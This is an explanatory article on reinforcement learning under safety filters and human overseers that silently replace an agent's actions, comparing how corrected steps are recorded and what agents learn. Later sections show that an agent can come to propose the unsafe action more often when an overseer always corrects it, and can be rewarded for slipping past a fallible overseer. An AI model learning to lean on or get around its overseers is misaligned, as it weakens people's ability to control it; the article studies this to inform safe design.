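# Which action an agent should learn from when an overseer silently corrects it

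## Proposed actions, executed actions and what the learner records

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its decisions. It observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many repetitions it moves towards the choices that brought more reward. The method is attractive for robots and drones because nobody has to supply the right answers in advance, but an agent that learns by trial will try things its owners do not want tried. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the examples of a drone that gets good results by flying too close to obstacles and a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly.

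Designers often put something between an agent and the world that can replace an action before it takes effect. The word *overseer* here covers safety filters, shields, safeguards and people with a stop button. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, divides a safety filter into a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention mechanism that replaces the unsafe ones. Actions can also change for more mundane reasons before they take effect. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that draws its command from a bell curve whose centre has drifted outside the permitted range, so the software clips the command to the limit. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) also lists defective motors and the random noise that designers add to make an agent explore.

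In all these cases, the agent's policy chose one action, the *proposed action*, but a different one, the *executed action*, took effect. A learning algorithm needs a single action for each outcome in its data, so someone has to decide which of the two to record. That decision determines which action gets the credit or blame for the outcome.

### One step of the loop

For example, a delivery robot at a road junction can cross, wait or make a detour. Its *policy*, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, gives these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Waiting earns a reward of 1, a detour earns 4, and crossing would earn −20. The overseer changes every "cross" to "wait" and lets the other two actions through. For simplicity, the episode ends after this one action.

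The robot is at the junction, which is the state *s*. The policy draws an action *a*, in this case "cross". The overseer judges that action unacceptable in this state and sends "wait" to the motors instead, so the executed action *ã* is "wait". The world responds to the executed action with a reward *r* of 1 and a next state *s′*, here the end of the episode. The learning algorithm then uses the stored data to adjust the policy. The swap can't be detected from the reward or the next state, because both are the same as if the policy had chosen "wait" itself.

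An overseer that follows a fixed rule can be written as a function *F* with *ã* = *F*(*s*, *a*), and the reward depends on *F*(*s*, *a*). Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call such a filter perfect when it always returns a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. The overseer at the junction meets that description if crossing is the only unsafe action. Human overseers rarely meet it because they tire, change their minds and react late.

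Langlois and Everitt distinguish the robot's *virtual* policy, which the agent computes, from its *empirical* policy, which an onlooker would infer from its behaviour. At the junction, the virtual policy is 0.6 cross, 0.1 wait and 0.3 detour, and the empirical policy is 0 cross, 0.7 wait and 0.3 detour. The robot's average reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, whereas it would be −10.7 without the overseer.

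### What an update does with the data

The standard unit of experience is the *transition*, a tuple (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) of state, action, reward and next state. The algorithm has to estimate long-run consequences from many transitions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the *return* as the sum of rewards from now on, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. The *action value* *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy after that.

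Q-learning keeps an estimate of *Q* for every pair of state and action, and after each transition it moves one of them towards a new target:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The step size η controls how far the estimate moves. The maximum is over all actions *a′* available in the next state, so the target is calculated as if the agent will choose as well as it can from there on. Sarsa has the same form but replaces the maximum with *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for the action *a′* that the agent actually takes next. It is named after the data it uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

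Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, plays out an episode and then changes the policy's parameters θ for each step according to

θ ← θ + η *G* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

where *G* is the return from that step on (leaving out a discount factor that depends on the time step) and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave to the action. A positive *G* makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Most versions first subtract a baseline, often an estimate of the state's average return, so that only results better than usual raise the probability. PPO, a method that turns up in much of the recent work on safety filters, belongs to this family.

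In all three rules, the action in the tuple determines what changes. Suppose that every estimate at the junction starts at 0, that η is 0.5, and that the robot has just received a reward of 1 after a correction. Q-learning raises the value of whichever action is in the tuple, "cross" or "wait", to 0.5 and leaves the other at 0. A policy gradient likewise adjusts the probability of the action in the tuple.

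Sarsa's update also needs the next action, *a′*, so the same question arises again. Langlois and Everitt therefore distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa samples a new *a′* from the agent's own policy, whereas empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was executed, which may be the overseer's.

The algorithms also differ in whose actions they can learn from. *On-policy* algorithms, such as Sarsa, REINFORCE and PPO, assume that the data came from the current policy. *Off-policy* algorithms don't, so Q-learning can use transitions from an older version of the agent, another system's logs or a human demonstrator. (Copying the demonstrator's choices without regard to reward is a separate technique called imitation learning.) An overseer's "wait" did not come from the robot's policy, even though the robot could have chosen it, so it violates the on-policy assumption, but an off-policy algorithm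 can still learn from it.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the ways of altering an action into three. The most direct is *replacement*. If the proposal fails the safety check, the overseer discards it and executes a substitute that depends only on the state:

*ã* = *a* if the check passes, and *ã* = ψ(*s*) otherwise

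The replacement function ψ may draw at random from the safe actions, or it may call a failsafe controller, whose choices could also come from a person. At the junction, ψ substitutes a fixed failsafe action, regardless of the value the robot assigned to crossing.

*Projection* keeps as much of the proposal as it can. The overseer looks for the permitted action nearest to the one proposed, which for actions made of numbers means solving a small optimisation problem:

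*ã* = the permitted action *â* that minimises the distance between *a* and *â*

If the robot chose a speed and the limit were 2 metres per second, proposals of 3 and 5 would both become 2. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. Several proposed actions turn into the same executed action and bring identical returns, so the learner cannot tell them apart by their outcomes. They also assume that the permitted actions form a convex set, one without dents or gaps, because otherwise two permitted actions might be equally near the proposed one. Projection needs a sensible measure of distance, which choices such as "cross", "wait" and "detour" may not have.

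Both methods distort the distribution of executed actions. Projection concentrates probability at the edge of the permitted range, since every excessive proposal is moved there. A failsafe controller concentrates it on the failsafe action, which is why the probability of "wait" rises from 0.1 to 0.7 at the junction. Random replacement spreads the blocked probability evenly over the safe actions, so the agent explores more than it would under its own policy.

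Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, suggest a refinement for a shield that corrects the agent after it has chosen. The agent submits a ranking of actions instead of one, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe action. A robot that ranked crossing first and the detour second would then make the detour and earn 4.

With *masking*, the overseer acts earlier in the step, giving the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. For a finite set of actions, the usual method sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others until they sum to one. The robot's 0.1 and 0.3 become 0.25 and 0.75, and the probability of crossing becomes zero. In code, the mask changes the network's raw scores for the actions before a standard formula turns them into probabilities. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking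 in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) sets the score of a forbidden action to minus infinity, and its example turns three equal chances of one third into one half, one half and zero. A very large negative number has nearly the same effect. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that training on the masked probabilities still gives a valid policy gradient, and that the gradient for the score of a forbidden action is zero.

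With such a mask, the agent never proposes a forbidden action, so the overseer never has to substitute one, and the proposed and executed actions are the same. Krasowski and colleagues therefore treat the two ways of recording a step as equivalent under discrete masking. For continuous actions, their mask scales the agent's whole output range into the permitted range. If steering runs from −1 to 1 and only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe, an output of 0.8 becomes 0.4. The scaling changes safe outputs as well as unsafe ones, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that learning from the scaled values leads to inconsistencies.

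Masking is convenient, but the overseer must know the permitted actions before the agent chooses. Checking one proposal is often much easier than listing every acceptable action, and if the overseer can verify only one or a few actions, masking leaves the agent too little room to explore. A human supervisor usually reacts to what the machine is about to do. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that correction after the choice also works on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. Replacement and projection therefore remain in use, and both raise the problem of what to record.

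### Four records and the option of keeping none

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording a corrected step and compare them in a benchmark. All four use the true next state and start from the true reward. They differ in which action they record and whether they change the reward.

The *proposed-action record* pairs the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. Several papers call it "naive". The *penalised record*, or "adaption penalty", is the same pair with an amount *p* subtracted from the reward whenever the overseer stepped in. The penalty may be constant or, under projection, grow with the distance between the two actions. The *executed-action record*, or "safe action", pairs the executed action with its own outcome. The *double record* enters the corrected step twice, as a penalised record and as an executed-action record. A designer can also leave the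 corrected step out of the training data, making it a *dropped step*.

| What the designer chooses | General form | After one correction at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed-action record | (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) | (junction, cross, 1, end) |
| Penalised record | (*s*, *a*, *r* − *p*, *s′*) | (junction, cross, 1 − *p*, end) |
| Executed-action record | (*s*, *ã*, *r*, *s′*) | (junction, wait, 1, end) |
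| Double record | (*s*, *a*, *r* − *p*, *s′*) and (*s*, *ã*, *r*, *s′*) | (junction, cross, 1 − *p*, end) and (junction, wait, 1, end) |
| Dropped step | no entry | no entry |

With a penalty of 5, the reward in the penalised record would be −4. The table doesn't contain −20 because nobody crossed. When the robot proposes the detour, the overseer does nothing, and every row would hold (junction, detour, 4, end).

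Over a hundred visits with the policy unchanged, the robot will on average propose crossing 60 times, waiting 10 times and the detour 30 times. The proposed-action and penalised records contain these same counts. The executed-action record contains 70 waits and 30 detours, and does not distinguish the 60 imposed waits from the 10 that the robot chose. The double record has 160 entries. Dropping the corrected steps leaves 10 waits and 30 detours, the same proportions that masking would have produced.

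Researchers have not settled on one of these records. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed general-purpose methods with hard safety guarantees and noted which record each method used. Among the methods that replace or project actions, thirteen had an identifiable choice among the four. Six of these used the penalised record, five the proposed-action record, two the executed-action record and none the double record.

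The categories also aren't sharply separated. The survey lists the shielding method of Alshiekh and colleagues under the executed-action record, and their agent does update the executed action with the reward it earned. But they also offer two ways to handle the blocked proposal. The agent can assign it a punishment, a negative number used in place of the reward, which comes close to a double record. Or the agent can give the proposal the same reward as the executed action, which produces both a proposed-action record and an executed-action record.

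Recent systems still differ in what they record. *FAITH* (2026), a method for robots with many joints, uses the proposed-action record. It trains its task policy with PPO on the probabilities of the proposed actions and the returns of the filtered runs, and it adds no safety term to the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores both the proposed and the filtered action in each row of its data, so a designer could build any of the entries in the table from it. It also adds an "anticipation loss", a separate training term that pulls the policy's output towards the filtered action. This term partly serves as a penalty but leaves the recorded reward unchanged.

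### Two senses of "silent"

A *silent correction* is one that nobody signals to the agent, but an agent in training has two parts that could receive the signal. These are the update rule, which uses the stored data to change the policy, and the policy itself, which has access only to its input when it selects an action.

A correction is silent to the update rule when the training data do not contain the executed action. This happens whenever an engineer wraps the overseer and the environment into one piece of software and connects a standard algorithm to it. Oh and colleagues train their agents this way. The agent sends an action and receives a reward and a next state, but no information about the filter in between. The algorithm can then form only the proposed-action record, because it has no access to the executed action and cannot identify the corrected steps to drop them. The penalised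 record is a partial exception, because the wrapper can subtract the penalty before it passes the reward on. The learner then receives a lower reward with no indication of why.

In the other kind of silence, the policy has no input that reports a correction, but the designer can still choose any record in the table. Alshiekh and colleagues remark that an agent corrected after its choice need not know that it has a shield, yet in their scheme the learner receives the executed action for its update. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning works similarly. The agent supplies a policy, observes which action took effect and updates the value of that action, while its policy still depends only on the state.

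To make corrections visible to the policy as well, the designer has to add information to the state, such as a flag for "the last action was replaced" or the overseer's condition. Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank whose valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each change. A shield that enforces this rule has to track when the valve last moved, so it may block "close" at one moment and allow it at another, even when the water level is the same. In their general set-up, the learner can include the shield's internal state in its input, so it can distinguish the two moments.

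In longer tasks, a correction can also be more or less silent towards the policy, because the next state often reveals it. A robot that proposed to cross but is still at the kerb has evidence that something intervened, provided its input includes its previous proposal.

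## Learning from the proposed action

After a correction at the junction, the proposed-action record lists under "cross" a reward that the robot earned by waiting. The entry still accurately describes what happens when the robot *proposes* crossing while this overseer is on duty. If the overseer will always be on duty, the robot needs to know nothing else about crossing.

### The overseer as part of the environment

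This defence starts from the premise that the overseer follows a fixed rule *F*, whose output depends only on the state and the proposal. In that case the designer can redraw the line between the agent and the world so that the overseer falls on the world's side. Write *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) for the probability that executing *a* in state *s* leads to *s′*, and *r*(*s*, *a*) for the reward. A proposal then meets the composed functions

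*P̃*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = *P*(*s′* | *s*, *F*(*s*, *a*))

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *F*(*s*, *a*))

Together these define a Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning problem, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action, by rules that stay the same over time. The proposed-action record (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*) is a correct sample from the composed process, so an algorithm proven to converge on Markov decision processes converges here too. This includes on-policy algorithms, because the recorded action came from the current policy.

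At the junction, the composed rewards are 1 for "cross", 1 for "wait" and 4 for "detour", and Q-learning moves its estimates towards these values. A policy gradient with the average return of 1.9 as its baseline lowers the probability of crossing and waiting, whose rewards are 0.9 below the baseline, and raises the probability of the detour, whose reward is 2.1 above it. With either method, the robot learns to make the detour but doesn't learn that crossing carries a penalty of 20.

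Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) built a system on this principle in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. They wrapped a safety check around the environment and left the PPO learner's update rule unchanged. The learner took images as input, while a separate object detector located the hazards and a monitor derived from a formally verified model checked each action. When the monitor rejected a proposal, the wrapper chose a safe action uniformly at random. The composed reward of an unsafe proposal is then the average reward of the safe actions, and its transition probabilities are likewise averages over the safe actions. A random overseer therefore satisfies the premise as long as its probabilities are fixed.

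Their proof matches policies in the two environments. A policy that takes only safe actions behaves identically in both, because the wrapper never changes its actions. Every policy in the wrapped environment also corresponds to a safe policy in the original one, which a designer could construct by spreading the probability on unsafe actions evenly over the safe ones. With random replacement, the junction robot's 0.6 for crossing would split into 0.3 for waiting and 0.3 for the detour, bringing their totals to 0.4 for waiting and 0.6 for the detour. Matched policies produce the same transitions and expected rewards, so the best policy in the wrapped environment earns as much as the best safe policy in the original.

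Hunt and colleagues compared the wrapped learner with plain PPO on four simulated tasks. Plain PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, and the wrapped learner took none. Both earned a final reward of 10.5 in a simple collecting game. In adaptive cruise control, where a car must keep its distance from the one in front, the wrapped learner scored 967 and plain PPO 529. Scores were nearly equal on the two navigation tasks, with 0.228 and −0.225 for the wrapped learner and 0.233 and −0.25 for plain PPO. These are medians of at least four runs.

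### The theorem on filtered decision processes

Hunt and colleagues state their result for a learner that converges in the original environment, but their argument requires it to converge in the wrapped one. The 2025 theorem by Oh and colleagues fixes this mismatch and states the other conditions.

They begin with a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Avoiding those states one step at a time isn't enough, because a car speeding toward a wall may already be unable to stop before it crashes. They therefore take the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and count an action as safe if every state it could lead to next is in that set. With a perfect filter as the overseer, the filtered decision process consists of this set of states and the composed functions *P̃* and *r̃*.

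The theorem assumes that every training episode starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists. The filter and the world's transition probabilities and rewards must not change over time. Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove that the agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses and however much it explores. They also prove that any algorithm that converges in discounted decision processes with bounded rewards and unchanging rules also converges in the filtered process, provided that its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, hold there too.

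Their last result concerns performance. Suppose the learned policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered process. When the same filter executes it, it also comes within ε of the best return that any always-safe policy could earn in the original process. The proof compares two equations for the best achievable value of a state. In the filtered process that value satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *F*(*s*, *a*)) + γ E *V*(*s′*) ]

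where E denotes the average over next states. The maximum runs over every proposal, safe or not, but each proposal enters the equation only through *F*(*s*, *a*). A perfect filter turns every proposal into a safe action and every safe action into itself, so the possible outputs of *F* are exactly the safe actions. The maximum over all proposals is therefore the maximum over safe actions, which is what the equation for the original process contains. Each equation has a single solution, so the two values coincide.

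This step needs a permissive filter. If the filter rejected some safe actions, its outputs would form a smaller set and the maximum could fall. Suppose the overseer at the junction also turned the detour into "wait". All three proposals would then be worth 1, and the learner would converge to a policy that earns 1, although a safe policy could earn 4. Training would still be safe and the algorithm would still converge, but only to the best behaviour this overseer allows.

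Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one, the car drove past pillars to a goal, and in the other it circled as fast as it could inside a square wall. Exact methods for computing a perfect filter don't scale beyond about six continuous state dimensions, and these tasks had 40 or more, so the researchers trained approximations. The first filter used a learned estimate of whether the situation was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback controller, and allowed the action if the car could come to a stop. Over five runs per task, the second filter allowed no violations. The first allowed some, but fewer than were committed by either of two learners that trained without a filter.

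Final returns with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered learners. The simulating filter also sped up learning in the circling task, and Oh and colleagues suggest this was because it removed unproductive collisions from the training data. The results support the theorem only in part, because the simulating filter guarantees safety but nobody showed that it lets every safe action through. The experiments show only that a reasonably permissive filter did no harm in two tasks.

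### When the overseer changes, tires or leaves

Some overseers are designed to change. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that starts from a small region the designers trust and grows during training. At intervals, a program computes a larger region from the transitions collected so far, checks it against fresh data and, if it passes, installs it as the new shield. The shield may therefore block a proposed action early in training and allow the same action in the same state later.

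When the shield changes, old proposed-action records describe a decision process that no longer exists. Suppose an early shield at the junction blocks the detour as well as the crossing. The robot stores entries that pair "detour" with a reward of 1. Once the shield allows the detour, new entries pair it with 4, and a learner that samples old and new entries equally often will estimate 2.5. The robot would still prefer the detour here, but if the actions' values were closer, the old entries could reverse the ranking. On-policy methods are less affected because they discard their data after each round of updates. For a learner that reuses old data, Hashimoto and colleagues store the executed action, whose immediate outcome doesn't depend on which shield was in force.

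On a modified mountain-car task, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, all 30 of their shielded runs with this learner had no unsafe steps, compared with 9 of 30 unshielded runs. The car reached the goal in 28 shielded runs and 23 unshielded ones. Only the shield varied between the two sets of runs, so these results don't measure how much the choice of which action to record contributed.

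The premise can still hold when the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose the overseer at the junction fails to correct one proposed crossing in ten, at random. Proposing to cross is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. The rule is random but fixed, so the learner still converges, and it now learns that proposing to cross is the worst of the three choices. However, the agent really does cross some of the time while it learns, so training is no longer guaranteed to be safe. By the same arithmetic, an agent can also be rewarded for working around its overseer if the action the overseer misses has a high reward.

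Tiredness causes a different problem because the overseer's error rate changes over time. If the overseer misses nothing at the start of a shift and one crossing in five at the end, the value of the same proposal in the same state falls from 1 to −3.2. A learner that can't observe the time settles on some average of these values. The designer can restore the premise by adding the overseer's hours on duty to the state, much as Alshiekh and colleagues let the learner's input include the shield's internal state. This works if somebody can measure what the overseer's behaviour depends on. An overseer who relaxes after the robot has behaved well for a week is harder to model, because the state would have to include a summary of the robot's past behaviour.

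The argument no longer holds if the overseer is removed. Oh and colleagues state that their performance result holds for a policy executed through the same filter, and they recommend deploying the two together. Their theorem does not limit what the policy proposes, so a policy could propose a forbidden action in every state and still count as optimal, provided the overseer always substitutes the best safe action.

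The junction robot does something like this if the overseer turns "cross" into "detour" instead of "wait". The composed rewards become 4 for crossing, 1 for waiting and 4 for the detour. Q-learning ends with a tie between crossing and the detour, so the robot's proposal depends on how the program breaks ties.

A policy gradient can make the robot more likely to propose crossing, the action the overseer corrects. The average return at the start is 3.7, so crossing and the detour each beat the baseline by 0.3. If the policy keeps one adjustable score per action, the average change in a score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage over the baseline. That gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for crossing and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the detour. Crossing started out twice as likely, so its score rises twice as fast, and by the time the robot no longer proposes waiting, it proposes crossing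 more than two thirds of the time. Without the overseer, it would now average below −12, compared with −10.7 before training. Training has made the robot more dangerous to leave unsupervised, even though its average return under supervision has risen from 3.7 to 4.

### Action aliasing

The tie between "cross" and "detour" is a small case of action aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues describe which proposals the overseer merges when it uses projection. All unsafe proposals on a line extending outward at right angles from a point on the boundary of the permitted set land on that point. At a corner, a whole wedge of proposals lands on the corner. The outcome therefore contains no information about how far outside the limit a proposal was.

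How much this matters depends on which action the overseer substitutes. When it replaced crossing with waiting, crossing tied in value with a poor action, so the robot had reason to abandon both. The tie does harm when the substitute is the best safe action available, because the robot then has no reason to abandon the action it proposed. The robot can therefore learn more from a crude overseer that always stops it than from a skilful one that finds the best way to continue.

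Hunt and colleagues chose random substitutes for this reason, remarking that a fixed substitute gives the agent no incentive to avoid the unsafe proposal. They expected the greater variance of random outcomes to put the agent off, but the lower average matters at least as much. With random replacement, proposing to cross is worth the mean of 1 and 4, which is 2.5, while the detour is worth 4. The mean over safe actions is always below the value of the best one unless they are all equally good. However, random substitutes help the robot less while it is still learning. The untrained policy would average 2.8 with them, compared with 3.7 with an overseer that always picks the detour. When only one action is safe, random replacement is the same as fixed replacement, and the tie returns.

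### Filtering the environment or the policy

A designer who uses projection can treat the overseer as part of the environment or as part of the agent. Markgraf and colleagues compare the two. In what they call safe environment reinforcement learning, the projection is part of the environment, and the agent learns from the actions it proposes. In safe policy reinforcement learning, the projection is the last layer of the policy. The value estimates then refer to executed actions, and the training program differentiates through the projection to find how to adjust the proposed action.

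They prove that the best achievable values are the same in both arrangements. A given policy and overseer produce the same sequence of states and rewards whether the overseer is counted as part of the agent or part of the environment, and the agent can get any safe action executed by proposing it. Any behaviour possible in one arrangement is therefore possible in the other.

The updates on the way to that optimum can still differ. Markgraf and colleagues study actor-critic algorithms, in which the policy is the actor and a second network, the critic, estimates values that guide the actor's updates. Some of these algorithms have a stochastic policy, one that draws its action at random, and a critic that estimates only the value *v*(*s*) of a state. They judge an action by its *advantage*, the amount by which it did better than the state's average. A common estimate, called generalised advantage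 estimation, is

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ *v*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *v*(*s*ₜ)

*Â*ₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is a setting that controls how quickly later terms fade. No action appears in either line, so the estimate is the same whether the program regards the proposed or the executed action as the agent's own.

The policy gradient also contains the term ∇ log π(*a* | *s*), which does depend on an action. Projection concentrates probability on the boundary, so the executed action has no ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues showed in 2020 that using the proposal's log-probability instead gives an unbiased gradient. With that term, the two formulas are identical, so two programs that start with the same parameters and settings make the same update at every step and end with the same policy. The choice between the two arrangements therefore has no effect on learning in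 A2C, an algorithm of this type. Markgraf and colleagues exclude PPO and soft actor-critic from the analysis because those methods modify the basic gradient.

By contrast, algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, train an actor that outputs one action per state. They improve the actor by following the slope of the critic's estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) with respect to the action. Suppose the speed limit is 2 metres per second, the best speed is 1.5 and the policy currently proposes 5. In the environment arrangement, every proposal above 2 has the same value as driving at 2. The true value curve therefore has zero slope at 5, and following it does not move the proposal towards 1.5. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

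In the policy arrangement, the critic evaluates only executed speeds, and its slope at 2 correctly favours slowing down. But the chain rule multiplies that slope by the slope of the projection. Here the projection is the smaller of *a* and 2, and above the limit its output doesn't change when *a* changes, so the product is again zero. With two-dimensional actions and a limit on the first component only, the table of partial derivatives, called the Jacobian, is

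| | change in proposed *a*₁ | change in proposed *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| effect on executed *a*₁ | 0 | 0 |
| effect on executed *a*₂ | 0 | 1 |

The policy can still improve its second component, which moves the action along the boundary, but it gets no signal to move back towards the permitted region. Mathematicians call such a table rank-deficient because it loses one or more directions of change. At a corner where both components exceed their limits, every entry in the table is zero, so the policy learns nothing from that step.

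Markgraf and colleagues predicted that aliasing would do more damage in the policy arrangement, because the program computes the Jacobian exactly and its zeros are always there. A critic can be flat only to the extent that the neural network reproduces the flatness of the true values. The network's errors usually leave some slope, which may happen to lead the policy back.

They illustrate both failures with 50 policy updates in a single state of a drone-balancing task. Without a safeguard, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. In the environment arrangement, it settled on an unsafe proposal whose projection was not the best safe action. In the policy arrangement, it made no progress perpendicular to the boundary. In a similar navigation example, it got stuck at a corner of the permitted set.

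### Penalties that grow with distance

The usual cure in the environment arrangement is a penalised record in which the penalty is the squared distance between the two actions, multiplied by a weight *w*:

*p* = *w* ‖*a* − *ã*‖²

With a weight of 1 and a speed limit of 2, a proposal of 3 receives a penalty of 1 and a proposal of 5 receives a penalty of 9. The value curve now rises towards the limit from every point beyond it. A constant penalty would be the same for 3 and 5, which would leave the curve flat between them, with a sudden drop at the limit. This may be why agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none in earlier studies that Markgraf and colleagues cite.

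The penalised action value is the ordinary one minus the expected sum of discounted future penalties. The learner therefore also avoids safe actions that lead to situations where corrections are common.

Markgraf and colleagues point out that the penalty changes what the agent is optimising. In principle, it need not lower the best achievable return, because a policy that proposes the best safe action itself is never penalised. Among policies that result in the same executed actions, the penalty favours those that need no correction. At the junction, distance has no meaning, but any positive constant penalty breaks the tie between crossing and the detour. In practice, a stochastic policy whose best action lies close to the boundary will sometimes stray over it and be penalised, so it learns to keep further away than it should. A larger penalty weight makes this worse.

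A penalty in the reward can't fix the policy arrangement, because the projection's Jacobian still cancels the outward component of the critic's gradient. Earlier work instead added the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions directly to the actor's loss. That term vanishes once the proposal reaches the boundary, so it can't push the policy into the interior of the permitted set, and it doesn't include penalties from later steps. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, a second critic that estimates the future penalties following from a proposal. Its gradient reaches the actor without passing through the projection, so it can also move the policy into the interior.

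### Results on four control tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared all these variants on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. They trained each variant seven times and tested every policy on ten random seeds. For the modified variants, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the mean returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights for each modified variant. Higher returns, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

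| Task | Environment, plain | Environment with distance penalty | Policy, plain | Policy with distance loss | Policy with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

The results for the plain variants matched the prediction. The policy arrangement was slightly ahead on the pendulum but well behind on the other three tasks, where several of its training runs failed to converge. Both of its remedies improved the mean return on every task. In statistical tests, at least one of the two repaired versions always did as well as the penalised environment version or better. However, differentiating through the projection made training take about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, depending on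 the task. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the plain environment arrangement is a strong baseline, particularly where the weight of a penalty is hard to tune.

The distance penalty did not reliably raise returns in the environment arrangement. It raised them on the drone and slightly in navigation, by less than the standard deviation of the penalised results, and lowered them on the other two tasks. The comparison favoured the modified variants even so, since each had four attempts at a good weight. A poor weight could reduce the return considerably, as on the pendulum, where a weight of 2 lowered it to −45.5.

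For A2C, the plain arrangements gave identical results, as the proof implies. Aliasing still affected stochastic policies. On the pendulum, plain A2C scored −177.1 and the safeguard intervened 170 times per test episode. A penalty with a weight of 0.5 raised the return to −24.6 and nearly eliminated the interventions, while a weight of 2 raised it only to −156.4. The penalty also raised the return on the drone, from −66.1 to −50.3. In navigation, where the best route runs close to the obstacles, even the best weight lowered the return from −19.5 to −22.0.

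The intervention counts give some idea of what would happen without the overseer. With plain TD3 in the environment arrangement, the safeguard corrected the drone 194 times per test episode, so the policy and the safeguard together earned the return of −49.4. The best-scoring penalty weight cut the corrections to 46, still too many to remove the safeguard. In navigation, a weight of 2 raised them from 84 to 97. TD3 with a penalty stopped needing corrections in the tests only on the pendulum and in the building. On the pendulum, the plain policy had hardly needed any. In the building, weights of 1 and 2 cut corrections from 17 per episode to zero, but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1 and −20.9, respectively.

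## Learning from the executed action and the bias it brings

The junction robot earned its reward of 1 by waiting, so an agent that learns from the executed action records that reward under "wait". The entry stays true if somebody loosens the safety rules, replaces the supervisor or switches the filter off, because waiting at this junction earns 1 no matter who chose it. Recording the reward under "cross" would be accurate only while the overseer keeps replacing crossing with waiting.

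The executed action can also serve as a demonstration. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) suggests treating the safety filter as an expert, so that the learner stores the filter's safe action in place of its own. The suggestion applies only to off-policy algorithms. The arithmetic at the junction shows why on-policy algorithms have to store the proposed action.

### The shield of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shield for a learner that updates on the executed action. Before training, a program combines the safety rules and a coarse model of the environment into a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The shield blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation. In their water tank example, the tank can hold 100 litres and its inflow can reach 2 litres per second. Given the three-second rule for the valve, the shield blocks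 the agent from opening it when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

The agent can also update the blocked proposal, either with a punishment or with the same reward. At the junction, a punishment of −5 would eventually give "cross" a value of −5, and the shared reward would give it a value of 1. Both are below the detour's value of 4, so a Q-learning robot would end up proposing the detour.

Alshiekh and colleagues still keep the shield on after training. With the shared reward, the best policy can still contain unsafe proposals. With the punishment, the agent learns that unsafe proposals are bad, but its final policy isn't guaranteed to avoid them.

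An agent that submits a ranking can make several updates from one step. If the shield rejects all three actions in a ranking and picks a fourth, the agent can update all four. With the shared reward, the number stored under a blocked action then depends on the rest of the ranking. A robot that ranked crossing first and the detour second would store 4 under "cross", but it would store 1 if it ranked waiting second. Convergence again requires the shield to follow a fixed rule. When a ranking contains no safe action, the shield must choose its substitute with probabilities that stay the same over time, although they may depend on the state and the ranking.

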